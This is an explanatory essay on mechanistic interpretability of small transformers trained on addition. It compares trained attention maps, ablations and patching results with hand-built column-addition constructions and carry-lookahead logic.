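# Whether transformers trained on arithmetic learn the circuits people would design for it

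## Column addition, transformers, and what counts as a match

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Transformers underlie today's large language models, and a small one trained only on solved sums can learn to add. Researchers can also make a transformer that adds without training it. They choose every weight (the adjustable numbers in the network) by hand so that each part performs a stated step of a known procedure, usually the column addition taught in schools. Such a network, or a proof that suitable weights exist, is called a construction. A trained model gets its weights from an optimizer, a program that starts from random values and adjusts them, example by example, to reduce errors. Both networks can give correct answers, but they may not compute them in the same way.

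There is good reason to doubt that trained transformers learn the circuits people would design. A construction proves that a transformer can do a task, which theorists call expressivity. It does not prove trainability, which means that an optimizer can find weights that work. Parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, illustrates the difference. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) notes that a published construction solves parity, while successful training has needed carefully staged curricula. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can do with what trained ones did. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. The "easy" predictions tend to rest on handcrafted constructions, which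 training is not guaranteed to find, and even when training succeeds, it may find a different solution.

### Column addition

Number the columns from the right, starting at 0 for the units. Let a_i and b_i be the two digits in column i, c_i the carry coming into it, and s_i the answer digit. Then

s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) mod 10

c_(i+1) = 1 if a_i + b_i + c_i is at least 10, and 0 otherwise

with c_0 = 0, since nothing carries into the units. "Mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10. For 653 + 49, with 49 padded to 049:

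| Column | a_i | b_i | Carry in | Total | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units (i = 0) | 3 | 9 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens (i = 1) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds (i = 2) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The answer is 702. The digits in the tens column sum to 9, and that column sends a carry only because it receives one from the units. A column whose digits sum to 8 or less never sends a carry, one whose digits sum to 10 or more always does, and one whose digits sum to 9 does so only if it receives one. A carry can therefore travel through a run of columns that each sum to 9, as in 999 + 1, where the carry from the units passes through the tens and hundreds.

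Long carry chains are rare in random sums. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, so a given column passes a carry through about one time in ten, and five such columns in a row occur about once in 100,000. A network could therefore get every long chain wrong and still score very well on a test of random sums.

With more than two numbers, the carry can exceed 1. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) give the general rule that the carry is the column total divided by 10, rounded down. With four numbers, the carry can reach 3.

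### A transformer at work on 653 + 49

Most of these models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information from itself and earlier positions, but not later ones. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) uses 653 + 49 as its running example. Both operands are padded to the same length and the answer is written backwards, so the network receives 653+049= and has to produce 2070, which is 0702 reversed.

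Each character is one token, the unit the network handles. The network looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of numbers, and combines this with a position encoding, a second vector that marks where the token stands. The network needs this position information. Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer without position encodings must give 653+049= and 356+049= the same first output, even though the correct units digits are 2 and 5, because the two inputs contain the same tokens and end with the same one. They calculate that such a network could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums entirely right.

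The residual stream starts as the vector at each position, and every later part of the network adds its output to this running total. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that layers use to pass results to one another and that does no computation itself.

Attention heads move information between positions. Write x_m for the vector at position m. A head multiplies it by three matrices to get a query q_m = W_Q x_m, a key k_m = W_K x_m and a value v_m = W_V x_m. The query stands for what the position is looking for, the key for what it offers to a search, and the value for what it hands over. The head scores each available position n by the dot product of q_m and k_n, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

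A_mn = exp(q_m · k_n) / (sum of exp(q_m · k_n') over all n' up to m)

The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream at position m. The table of weights A is the head's attention pattern. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs.

Suppose the network has already written 2 and 0 and now needs the hundreds digit, 7. It computes this digit at the position of the 0 it just wrote. One attention head can put weight one half on each of the two hundreds digits, 6 and 0, which gives their average, 3. Another can read the tens column, where the 5, the 4 and the written 0 together show whether there is a carry. Cho and colleagues divide the work between two heads along these lines in their hand-built adder.

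The MLP then transforms the vector y at each position separately, computing W_2 φ(W_1 y + b_1) + b_2, where φ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without φ, the MLP could only scale and add, so it couldn't produce the drop from 9 back to 0 in a column sum. In the example, the MLP has to double the 3, add the carry, and check whether the total has reached 10. A final matrix scores every token in the vocabulary, and the network outputs the one with the highest score, which here is 7. The network then appends the 7 to its input and repeats the computation for the next digit.

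### Three jobs, and the parts that can do them

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who maintains a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers, says any adder must align the digits in the same column, do the arithmetic within each column, and pass carries along. He assigns alignment to attention, the arithmetic to MLPs, and carrying to the token-by-token output, in which each written digit becomes input for the next.

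The first of these assignments is nearly forced, because only attention moves information between positions. The MLP is the natural place for within-column arithmetic, though an attention head that averages two digits has already done most of the addition. Carrying allows the most variation. A network can recover a carry from the digits it has written or compute it again from the operands through attention, and one entry with hand-set weights in Papailiopoulos's contest gets its carries from a running sum computed by attention. Trained models that add correctly can therefore divide the work in different ways, and they probably differ most from any particular design in how they carry.

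### Why the order of the answer matters

People write the answer to a column addition from right to left, but a language model that writes 702 in the ordinary way has to begin with the 7. Whether that digit is 7 or 6 depends on the carry out of the tens column, which depends on the units because the tens digits sum to 9. In general, the first digit can depend on every digit of both operands, so the network has to resolve the entire carry chain before writing anything. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) state this as a lemma in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. The lemma also states that when the units digit is written first, each answer digit depends only on the two digits in its column and one carry.

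The reversed format also makes the carry out of a column easy to recover from three visible digits, a_i, b_i and s_i, however long the chain of carries before it. The column formulas give a_i + b_i − s_i = 10c_(i+1) − c_i, which is 9 or 10 when the column produces a carry and 0 or −1 when it does not. For the tens column of 653 + 49, the result is 5 + 4 − 0 = 9, so the column produces a carry.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of digit order on three-digit addition with a transformer of about 10.6 million weights. Trained on sums written normally, it levelled off at slightly over 85% accuracy, even with 10,000 examples. With the answer digits reversed, it went from failure to near-perfect addition somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) likewise reports that training took many more passes through the data with the normal order, for both addition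 and multiplication.

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the reversed format makes a network learn the school method. They trained a network of the same size on a million sums of four numbers, each below 1,000. The ordinary format converged faster overall, and in both formats the network mastered the highest digit first and the units last. Their explanation is that the leading digit of an operand carries some information on its own about the leading digit of the answer, whereas no single operand digit carries any on its own about the lower digits.

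Zhao and colleagues then left the thousands digit out of the training objective in the reversed format. The other three digits stayed near a 90% error rate, which is what guessing gives. In the column formulas, the units digit does not depend on the thousands digit, so a learner following the school procedure should still have learned it. This does not prove that the finished network adds by some other method, because Zhao and colleagues measured errors without identifying a circuit, and their four-number sums are harder than the two-number sums Lee and colleagues used. But it does show that although reversing the answer makes a simple procedure available, a model need not learn it in the expected order, or perhaps at all.

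### Five levels of match

"The trained model does what the design does" can mean at least five things.

1. **Same outputs.** The two networks give the same answers on the inputs in question.
2. **Same subtasks.** Both compute the same intermediate results, such as a column sum without carry and a separate carry.
3. **Same attention pattern.** Corresponding heads read from the same positions with similar weights.
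4. **Same representation of numbers.** Both encode digits and sums in the same form inside the residual stream, up to a change of coordinates.
5. **Same weights up to symmetry.** One set of weights turns into the other through changes that cannot affect any computation.

Only the last guarantees all the others. Agreement at any other level can leave the next one open.

Two systems can produce the same outputs by different methods. A table of all 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, for example, gives every correct sum without carrying. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and made a hundred variants of each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, but a score based on the similarity of their internal vectors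 averaged 0.43 among the different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) gives useful names to the subtasks of addition. "Base add" sums a pair of digits, "use carry" adds an incoming carry, and "use carry and further carry" also passes one to the next column. In a model trained on five-digit addition, separate heads appeared to handle base add and use carry. However, the researchers had picked the number of heads that gave the clearest separation, so the division is partly a result of that choice.

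Transformers can perform the same subtask with different attention patterns. To compute 6 + 0, one head can attend to both digits with weight one half and double the result, or two heads can each attend to one digit with weight one. Either way, the same sum reaches the residual stream. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained two four-layer transformers on two-digit addition, one normally and one with a penalty on attention links. Both added correctly. The standard model spread its attention over nearly everything, while the penalized model attended to the matching digits in its first layer and to carry information in its second only when there was a carry. A designer would easily recognize this second pattern, but it appeared only in the model trained with the penalty.

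Attention patterns don't show what a head copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it moves, since W_Q and W_K determine where it reads and W_V and W_O determine what it moves. Two heads could have identical attention maps, both attending to the 6 and the 0, while one passes the digits on as lengths along a line and the other as points around a circle.

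Comparing weights is the strictest test, but comparing them directly fails because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two heads in a layer rearranges the weight matrices but leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the layer only adds up the heads' outputs. Rotating the residual stream can also change the weights without changing the result. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, which hold the column sum 6 and the carry 1, and a later part reads them with weights (1, 1) to get 7. A quarter turn changes (6, 1) to (−1, 6) and the reading weights to (−1, 1), and the result is still (−1)(−1) + (1)(6) = 7. Real transformers also rescale the stream before each part reads it. *ARO* (2026) shows that with RMSNorm, a common rescaling that divides a vector by its overall size, rotating every matrix that touches the stream leaves the network's function exactly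 unchanged.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) catalogue these symmetries in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. MLP units can be reordered, as heads can. Within a head, an invertible matrix inserted into the queries cancels against its counterpart in the keys, so it makes sense to compare the product of the query and key matrices, and the product of the value and output matrices. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that some position encodings restrict which matrices can be inserted into the queries and keys this way. The number of heads can also differ, because one head can be split into two with the same attention pattern, each contributing a share of the output.

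Two networks can have the same internal representations but different weights. Write r(x) for "x if positive, otherwise 0". An MLP can detect a carry from a column total x by computing r(x − 9) − r(x − 10), which is 0 up to 9 and 1 from 10 on. It can also compute 2r(x − 9.5) − 2r(x − 10). Both formulas give the same result for every whole number, but no reordering or rescaling of units turns one into the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that when transformers were trained from different random starts, their internal vectors matched up to a rotation but their weights did not, because each component had several settings that produced the same output from the same input.

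## Comparing attention maps with the designed patterns

The quickest way to compare a trained adder with a designed one is to look at which positions their heads attend to. Cho and colleagues did this with the one-layer, two-head adder they had built by hand. They trained a transformer with the same number of layers and heads on 100,000 sums of numbers up to five digits long, then ran it on 10,000 sums of six-digit numbers. They averaged each head's attention pattern over all 10,000 sums and blanked out every weight below 0.01. They report a "striking similarity" between the resulting patterns and those of the hand-built adder.

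### Two heads on 653 + 49

Call the design's two heads the column head, which reads the column to be written, and the carry head, which reads the one just finished. On 653 + 49 they read these digits:

| Digit to write next | Column head reads | Carry head reads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (units) | 3 and 9 | no digits, only the plus and equals signs |
| 0 (tens) | 5 and 4 | 3, 9 and the written 2 |
| 7 (hundreds) | 6 and 0 | 5, 4 and the written 0 |

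Each head also gives the marker that opens every sequence the same weight as each digit it attends to. Just before the network writes the 7, the column head puts one third of its weight on each of the marker, the 6 and the 0. The carry head puts one quarter of its weight on each of the marker, the 5, the 4 and the written 0.

Cho and colleagues describe the trained heads in the same terms. In one map, each answer position attends to the two digits of the column to be written, while in the other it attends to the two operand digits and the answer digit of the column just finished. They conclude that the model "spontaneously learns two separate components of the addition task", which are adding without carries and predicting the carries. They describe the trained maps only in terms of digits, so the likeness they claim is mainly about which digits each head attends to, and less about the exact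 weights. The test sums were one digit longer than any in training, which suggests that the pattern is not tied to the training lengths.

Any one-layer model that adds correctly would show part of this likeness. With only one layer, the position that writes the answer can use a digit only by attending to it directly. A model that gets the 7 right must therefore attend to the 6 and the 0, and it cannot work out the carry from fewer digits than the 5, the 4 and the written 0. The heads could still have attended to other tokens as well, or divided these digits among themselves differently.

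Much of the attention pattern also comes from the input format. Position coupling gives digits of the same column the same position number. If the numbering of 653 + 049 starts at 6, both hundreds digits get 6, both tens digits get 7, both units digits get 8, and each answer digit gets the number of its column. When the network has just written the 0 in the tens column, the tokens numbered 7 are the 5, the 4 and that 0. The tokens numbered 6 are only the two hundreds digits of the operands, because the network has not yet written the answer's hundreds digit. A head that attends to tokens with the same number as the current one therefore reads three digits, and a head that attends to tokens numbered one lower reads two.

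So the researchers supplied most of the digit alignment that the heads might seem to have discovered. Training still had to establish which vector counts as "one below", because the network learns a separate vector for each position number and these vectors start in no particular order. The hand-built adder avoids this problem by giving each digit both the vector for its own number and the vector for the next. But coupling clearly helped a great deal. Cho and colleagues note that one-layer models without it had trouble fitting even the sums they trained on.

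However, nothing in the format or the training objective required one head to attend to the new column and the other to the old one. A single head could do both jobs by giving the hundreds digits twenty times as much weight as the tens digits. Its output would then encode both column sums unambiguously, because two digits never add up to more than 18. The MLP could separate the two sums and take the written 0 from its own position. Training could have produced that arrangement, or many messier ones, but it produced the one in the design. Quirke and Barez had also reported heads with different subtasks in a one-layer, three-head model trained on five-digit addition.

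The split is the strongest evidence in the comparison, but it comes from one trained model with exactly as many heads as the design. Most of the accuracy experiments in the same paper used four or eight heads per layer, and a model with extra heads could divide the work among them quite differently.

### Adding eleven numbers

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, made a similar comparison for sums of many numbers. Their model writes running totals in a scratchpad before the answer. For 57 + 48 + 96 it writes 000, 750, 501 and 102, which are 0, 57, 105 and 201 with their digits reversed. At each stage it only has to add the next operand to the latest total. Every token gets two position numbers, one for its column and one for its number's place in the list.

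Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer, four-head model on sums of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. They then averaged its attention over 1,000 sums of eleven numbers with eleven digits each and displayed the maps of certain heads. At most steps, each of these heads attends mainly to a small, fixed number of earlier tokens, typically one digit in an operand and one in the previous total. For example, to begin writing 102, the model needs the 6 of the operand 096 and the 5 of the previous total 501. On the map, the operand digits form short lines sloping opposite to the long line of scratchpad digits, because the operands are written in normal order and the totals in reverse. Cho and colleagues again call the pattern strikingly similar to their construction.

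For contrast, they show a model that writes only the final answer. Its attention map has eleven parallel lines, one for each operand, so the model reads the digits of a column in all eleven numbers at once. The scratchpad surely explains part of the difference, since a model without running totals has to gather all eleven digits. But the comparison was not controlled, because the model without a scratchpad had six layers of eight heads and used FIRE, a position encoding based on the distance between tokens, instead of coupled position numbers.

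That second model is also relevant to the doubt about position coupling. It was trained without being given which digits share a column, yet at least one of its heads aligned them across eleven numbers. Digit alignment can therefore emerge from training without coupled positions, at least in a larger network.

However, the eleven tidy lines in the same map almost certainly come from sums that the model mostly got wrong. Cho and colleagues report that models without a scratchpad got almost no sums entirely right outside their training range, and sums of eleven numbers with eleven digits each lie just outside it. The model may have got many of the individual digits right, since a single wrong digit counts as a failure. Even so, a head can attend to all the right digits in a network that gives the wrong answer.

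Blanking small weights matters more here than in the two-head comparison. A six-digit sum has about twenty tokens, so blanking weights below 0.01 could hide nearly a fifth of a head's attention. Eleven eleven-digit numbers with all their running totals take 322 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over them would give each about 0.003, and its row of the map would be entirely black. The bright lines are real, but the map could be hiding a lot of diffuse attention around them.

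### A score in place of the eye

Cho and colleagues made the two-head comparison by eye. They set no similarity score beside it, and no baseline such as the map of an untrained network. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, use a measure that could fill the gap. They wanted to know why transformers trained on algorithmic tasks often make no visible progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. Write A_ij for the attention that position i gives to position j, and Ω for the set of pairs (i, j) in which j is relevant to the output at i. Their attention progress measure is

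APM = (sum of |A_ij| over the pairs in Ω) / (sum of |A_ij| over all pairs)

or the share of all attention that falls on relevant tokens. The absolute values are there because their main model uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and so allows negative weights.

Gopalani and Hu's main task is simpler than column addition. The network receives sixteen numbers and must add each one to the number before it, keeping the remainder after division by 17. During training, the measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8, and the rise began while the error was still flat. The network learned the task sooner when they multiplied the attention on the relevant pairs by ten from the start, and later when they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5. Starting with the embeddings and the attention layer's query and key weights from a trained network removed the plateau in the error, but starting with a trained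 MLP made little difference.

On this task, then, learning where to attend was the slow part. If the same is true of column addition, position coupling provides much of what would otherwise be hardest for the network to learn. This makes the resemblance between the trained and designed maps less surprising.

Scores on this measure would be more informative than the phrase "striking similarity". If Ω contains only the digits each head needs, the designed column head in the two-head adder scores 2/3 and the designed carry head 3/4, because the start marker takes the rest of the attention. Eleven tokens are available when the network is about to write the 7, so a head that spread its attention evenly would score 2/11, or 0.18, on the column head's digits and 3/11, or 0.27, on the carry head's. A trained column head that scored 0.6 would therefore be close to the design, while one that scored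 0.2 would be hardly better than a head with no preference at all.

The measure would not be conclusive, though, because it ignores how a head divides its attention among the relevant tokens. A column head with all its weight on the 6 and none on the 0 would get a perfect score, even though it needs both digits to compute the sum. Someone also has to choose Ω in advance, so a network that adds by another method will score badly however well it adds.

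Pooling the heads would hide how they divide the work, which is what makes the two-head result interesting. Gopalani and Hu also trained a transformer to add numbers of up to four digits, with the answer reversed. In the one map they show for this task, the answer positions attend to the relevant digits of the operands and, somewhat less, to the preceding digits, presumably for the carry. This single map seems to combine both jobs, with unequal weights. If Ω included the digits of both columns, this network and one with two specialised heads could get the same score.

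### Averages, and maps that are hard to read

Averaging attention over thousands of sums can also mislead. A head that puts full weight on a digit for half the inputs and none for the rest has the same average as a head that always puts half its weight there. This could realistically happen with carries. In the two-digit adder that Draye and colleagues trained with a penalty on attention links, the second layer reads carry information only when there is a carry. Roughly half the columns in random sums of long numbers produce one, so an averaged map would show this on-off behaviour as a steady, weaker line.

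Long carry chains disappear from the averages altogether, since ten thousand random six-digit sums will probably include none that runs through five columns.

The ordinary adder in the study by Draye and colleagues raises a different problem, because its diffuse map suggests no procedure. Depth may explain much of the contrast with the clean two-head maps. In a four-layer network like this one, information about a digit can pass through several other positions before it reaches the answer, so no single map has to show the answer position reading the digits it needs. Information can't take such indirect routes in a one-layer network, so clean maps from one-layer adders are weak evidence that deeper adders will have clean maps too.

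The penalised adder's attention map is readable because Draye and colleagues changed how its attention works. They gave every attention link an on-off switch and penalised open links during training, so that an unused link carries exactly nothing instead of a small amount. This change may only make the map cleaner, with the ordinary adder following the same school-like procedure beneath its diffuse attention.

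Draye and colleagues conclude that the penalty reorganises the computation and does more than prune the original circuit, although their evidence comes from GPT-2, an older language model, and not from the adders. They compared the links that stayed open in each head of the penalised GPT-2 with the strongest links of the same head in the original. Across 300 passages of text, only about 5 to 10% coincided, against 2 to 5% for heads paired at random. There was more overlap, 40 to 50%, in which heads mattered for a given task. They did not test whether the penalty also reorganises the computation in adders. If it does, the tidy map shows that a transformer can learn something like the school method when trained with the penalty, but it is little evidence of what ordinary training finds.

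The random pairing is a baseline worth copying. It shows that the 8% overlap, though small, exceeds chance. Without such a baseline, readers can't tell how much of a visual match between two attention maps is due to chance.

### What a head does with what it reads

Even if the trained and designed maps matched perfectly, they would not show what the heads do with the digits. In the design, the carry head passes on the sum of the three digits it reads, and the MLP computes the carry from that sum. A trained "three-token head" could read the same three digits but pass on nothing about the third, the written 0, because that digit is at the query position and is already in the residual stream there.

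The number representations could differ just as much, since the design stores each digit as a single number and the trained model had 512 numbers per token. Cho and colleagues write only that the first pattern "seems to correspond to the addition without carries", inferring what the head computes from where it reads.

Researchers who study language debated some years earlier whether attention patterns explain what a model does. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount that early work treated the most heavily attended words as the reasons for a model's decision. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. The same year, Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended words often changed little. Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with the resulting distinction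 between a plausible explanation, which matches what people expect, and a faithful one, which correctly predicts what happens when someone interferes with the model.

The two-head maps look roughly like what a person who knows column addition would draw. That makes them plausible, but it is also a reason for some caution, because attention to the right digits looks convincing whether or not the head's output affects the answer.

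The critique applies only partly to addition. In text, several words usually point to the same conclusion, so a model can often do without the one it attends to most. The digits in an addition problem are not redundant in this way, because changing any one of them changes the answer. If no head in a one-layer adder puts any weight on a digit, that is therefore firm evidence that the network isn't using it, since the network has no other way to get information about that digit. Attention to a digit is weaker evidence that the network is using it, because a head may read a digit and pass on nothing useful about it. In a deeper network, a lack of attention is not firm evidence either, because by the second layer the vector at one position may already hold information about digits at other positions.

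According to Kadem and Zheng, Jacovi and Goldberg later made faithfulness testable. If an explanation is faithful, removing a part described as important should harm the model's performance, and removing a part described as unimportant should not. For 653 + 49, if the carry head does what its attention map suggests, a network without that head should output 6 instead of 7 in the hundreds column. It should still get every sum without carries right.

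## Ablation and patching: whether heads do the jobs assigned to them

To test the prediction that an adder without its carry head will write 6 instead of 7 as the hundreds digit of 653 + 49, researchers must choose a replacement for the head's output, because the MLP still needs a vector to work on. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over many sums, and resample ablation with its output on another sum.

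Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can give different results even in a network that matches the design exactly. Suppose the carry head writes +1 for a carry and −1 for no carry. The mean is then close to zero, because about half the columns in random sums produce a carry. The MLP never received a value near zero in training, so under zero or mean ablation it might write 6 (no carry), 7 (carry) or something else. Resampling gives the MLP a value it did receive in training, but about half the time that value is another carry, and the MLP still writes the correct 7 by chance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to think of it as a component's neutral state. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation tests a single average vector, whereas resampling averages the effects of many real ones.

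The choice of replacement values can make a large difference. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test that keeps only the circuit behind a prediction and replaces everything else in the network. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. The paper's explanation is that zeros also remove the effect of components that were pushing against the predicted token, which makes the circuit look better than it is.

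### Swapping in a carry from another sum

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends choosing the other input deliberately. For 653 + 49 = 702, one could choose 653 + 41 = 694, which changes one digit of the input and removes the carry into the hundreds. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on 653 + 41 and saves what the carry head writes just before the hundreds digit, then runs 653 + 49 and overwrites the head's output at the same position with the saved vector. If the head supplies the carry, the hundreds digit should change from 7 to 6. Patching the column head in the same way should change nothing, because it reads 6 and 0 in both sums.

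The swap also shows whether a trained carry head passes on the written tens digit, which can't be determined from the head's attention map. Of the three digits the head reads, only that one differs between the two sums (0 in one, 9 in the other). If the head passes on only the 5 and the 4, the patch has no effect and the network still writes 7.

Copying a head's output from the sum without the carry into the sum with it tests whether the head's signal is necessary. The opposite copy, which should turn the 6 of 694 into a 7, tests whether the signal is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can give different results. If two heads each deliver the carry and either is enough, breaking one has no effect, and an experimenter who tests heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. If the network needs both heads, restoring only one has no effect.

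Path patching is narrower still, because the experimenter sends the swapped value to only one of the later parts that read it. The carry head's output goes into the residual stream, where both the MLP and the final matrix that scores the tokens read it. If the 7 still turns into a 6 when only the MLP receives the swapped value, the carry acts through the MLP, as it does in the design.

### When a network implements an algorithm

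Causal abstraction turns such swaps into a definition. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y at some location L and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm gives 6. If S takes the value it has on (4, 5, 6), which is 9, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. The experimenter makes the same swap in the network, copying the vector at L from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), and the network should also give 12. In general, for every pair of inputs a and a′,

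algorithm on a, with S taken from a′ = network on a, with L taken from a′

If this holds for every pair and for the other internal values, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Trained networks rarely match the algorithm on every swap, so researchers usually report the share of swaps that match, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls interchange intervention accuracy.

For 653 + 49, the matched pair would be the carry into the hundreds, c_2, and the carry head's output. The test is demanding because the replacement carry can come from any sum, so a head that mixed other information about the sum into its output would cause errors when the two sums differed in other digits. The swap also has to produce a particular wrong answer, whereas ablation can only show that something breaks. But passing is weak evidence of how the network encodes the carry, since a head could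 pass by writing a yes-or-no flag, or by writing the tens-column total and having the MLP compare it with 10. A pass is therefore evidence of shared subtasks, though *Parasite Features* (2026) concerns networks that pass even this test through spurious pathways.

### Five-digit addition with one layer

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) used ablation on a one-layer, three-head network that adds five-digit numbers and writes the answer from left to right. They first listed subtasks that any correct method must cover. "Base Add" gives the column sum without its tens digit, "Make Carry 1" checks whether the column sum reaches 10, and "Make Sum 9" checks whether it is exactly 9.

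Once the network has seen the whole question, each head moves through the digit pairs from left to right, one column per step. The heads are one step out of line with each other, so at any moment they cover three neighbouring columns. For the thousands digit of the answer, Quirke and Barez assign the work like this:

| Head | Column it reads | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Third | Thousands | Base Add, 0 to 9 |
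| Second | Hundreds | At least 10, exactly 9, or less |
| First | Tens | Carry or no carry |

That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and they propose that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each. They say they have not proved this part by experiment.

The most informative ablation used sums that need no carries. Replacing the first or second head's output with its mean raised the average loss from 0.05 to 0.08, while replacing the third's raised it to 3.7. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit, so 0.08 corresponds to a probability of about 92% and 3.7 to about 2.5%, which is worse than guessing. The network clearly needs the third head for these sums, but not the other two. This fits the assigned jobs well, although it doesn't show whether the second head really distinguishes three cases.

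Another of their tests is weaker than it looks, because a one-layer network could hardly have given any other result. They erased the residual stream at one token position at a time and found that only six positions mattered, from the equals sign to the second-last answer digit. They take this to mean that the network starts computing only after the question ends and then computes one answer digit per step. But the heads in a one-layer network read only the input vectors of earlier positions, never anything computed there, so what the layer computes at one position can affect only the prediction made at that position.

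The best evidence for their account is that it correctly predicts a failure. If the network uses only three columns at a time, it should get 45 + 55 = 100 right but 445 + 555 = 1000 wrong. The thousands digit in the second sum depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens and hundreds, but the heads reach down only as far as the tens. Working through their pseudocode by hand gives 0 for that digit. The trained network had low loss on the simple cases and high loss on sums with cascading carries.

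The pseudocode fails whenever two neighbouring columns each sum to 9 and a carry comes in from below, which happens in 1.35% of random five-digit sums. In later work, a one-layer network that reproduced these results got 12,621 sums wrong in a million, or 1.26%. If those test sums were random, the pseudocode's narrow window is enough to explain nearly the whole error rate. I would not expect such close agreement if the network added by a quite different method, but a list of which sums failed would be more convincing than the total.

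Quirke and Barez trained a second network with a different random start and optimizer, and found the same subtasks and the same weakness. The subtasks were divided most clearly among the heads when the network had three, the number they had chosen. With two heads, one seemed to do several jobs. With four, two heads had overlapping attention patterns and appeared to split a single job. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) found a similar division in a different kind of network, a two-layer encoder, in which every position can attend to every other. Its first layer was mostly responsible for adding the digits of each column.

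### Forty-six models

Quirke and Barez's one-layer network could not reliably add 445 + 555. They later did a larger study with Clement Neo, the current version of which dates from 2026. They tried four and five heads in a single layer, but this did not reduce the loss. The smallest network that reduced it substantially had two layers of three heads. A second layer lets the network gather the information it needs for a digit over more than a single attention step.

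They trained 46 models: 16 for addition, 7 for subtraction and 23 for both. In 60% of the training examples, they made the known hard cases more common, for instance by changing digits so that more columns summed to 9. Twenty-nine of the models had error rates below ten per million on each operation they had learned, and these models handled numbers of up to 13 digits. The altered training data limits what this shows about ordinary training, in which long carry chains are so rare that training does little to make a network learn them.

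These models also write the answer from left to right, so they must resolve the longest carry chain before writing the first digit. The three researchers derived a procedure for this from the accurate models. It gives each column one of three carry states: 0 if the two digits sum to 8 or less, 1 if they sum to 10 or more, and "uncertain" if they sum to 9, since the carry then depends on the columns to the right.

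An operation called TriAdd combines a column's state with the state of whatever lies to its right. If the column's own state is 0 or 1, that is the result. If it is uncertain, the result is the state from the right.

| Higher column | Lower state 0 | Lower state uncertain | Lower state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 0 | uncertain | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In 555 + 448, the hundreds digits sum to 9, as do the tens digits, so both columns are uncertain. The units sum to 13, so their state is 1. TriAdd of the tens and the units gives 1, and TriAdd of the hundreds with that result also gives 1, so the network can write the leading 1. The hundreds and tens digits are each 9 plus a carry, which leaves 0, and the units digit is 3, so the answer is 1003. With 443 in place of 448, the units column would have state 0, there would be no carries, and the answer would be 998.

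If the units digits sum to 9, the state stays uncertain to the end and then counts as 0, because nothing carries into the units.

### The same operation in hardware

Chip designers have used this scheme for decades. A simple electronic adder passes each carry from one column to the next, so longer numbers take longer to add. A carry-lookahead adder avoids this wait. The textbook chapter *Arithmetic Circuits* describes how each column gets one of three statuses before any carry arrives: "kill", "generate" or "propagate". In binary, a column kills a carry when both bits are 0, generates one when both are 1, and propagates an incoming carry when they differ. The trained models' three states are the decimal equivalents, with sums of at most 8, at least 10 and exactly 9. The chapter's table for combining two statuses is identical to the TriAdd table. The chapter also starts every chain with a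 "kill" below the lowest column, which ensures that no "propagate" remains at the end.

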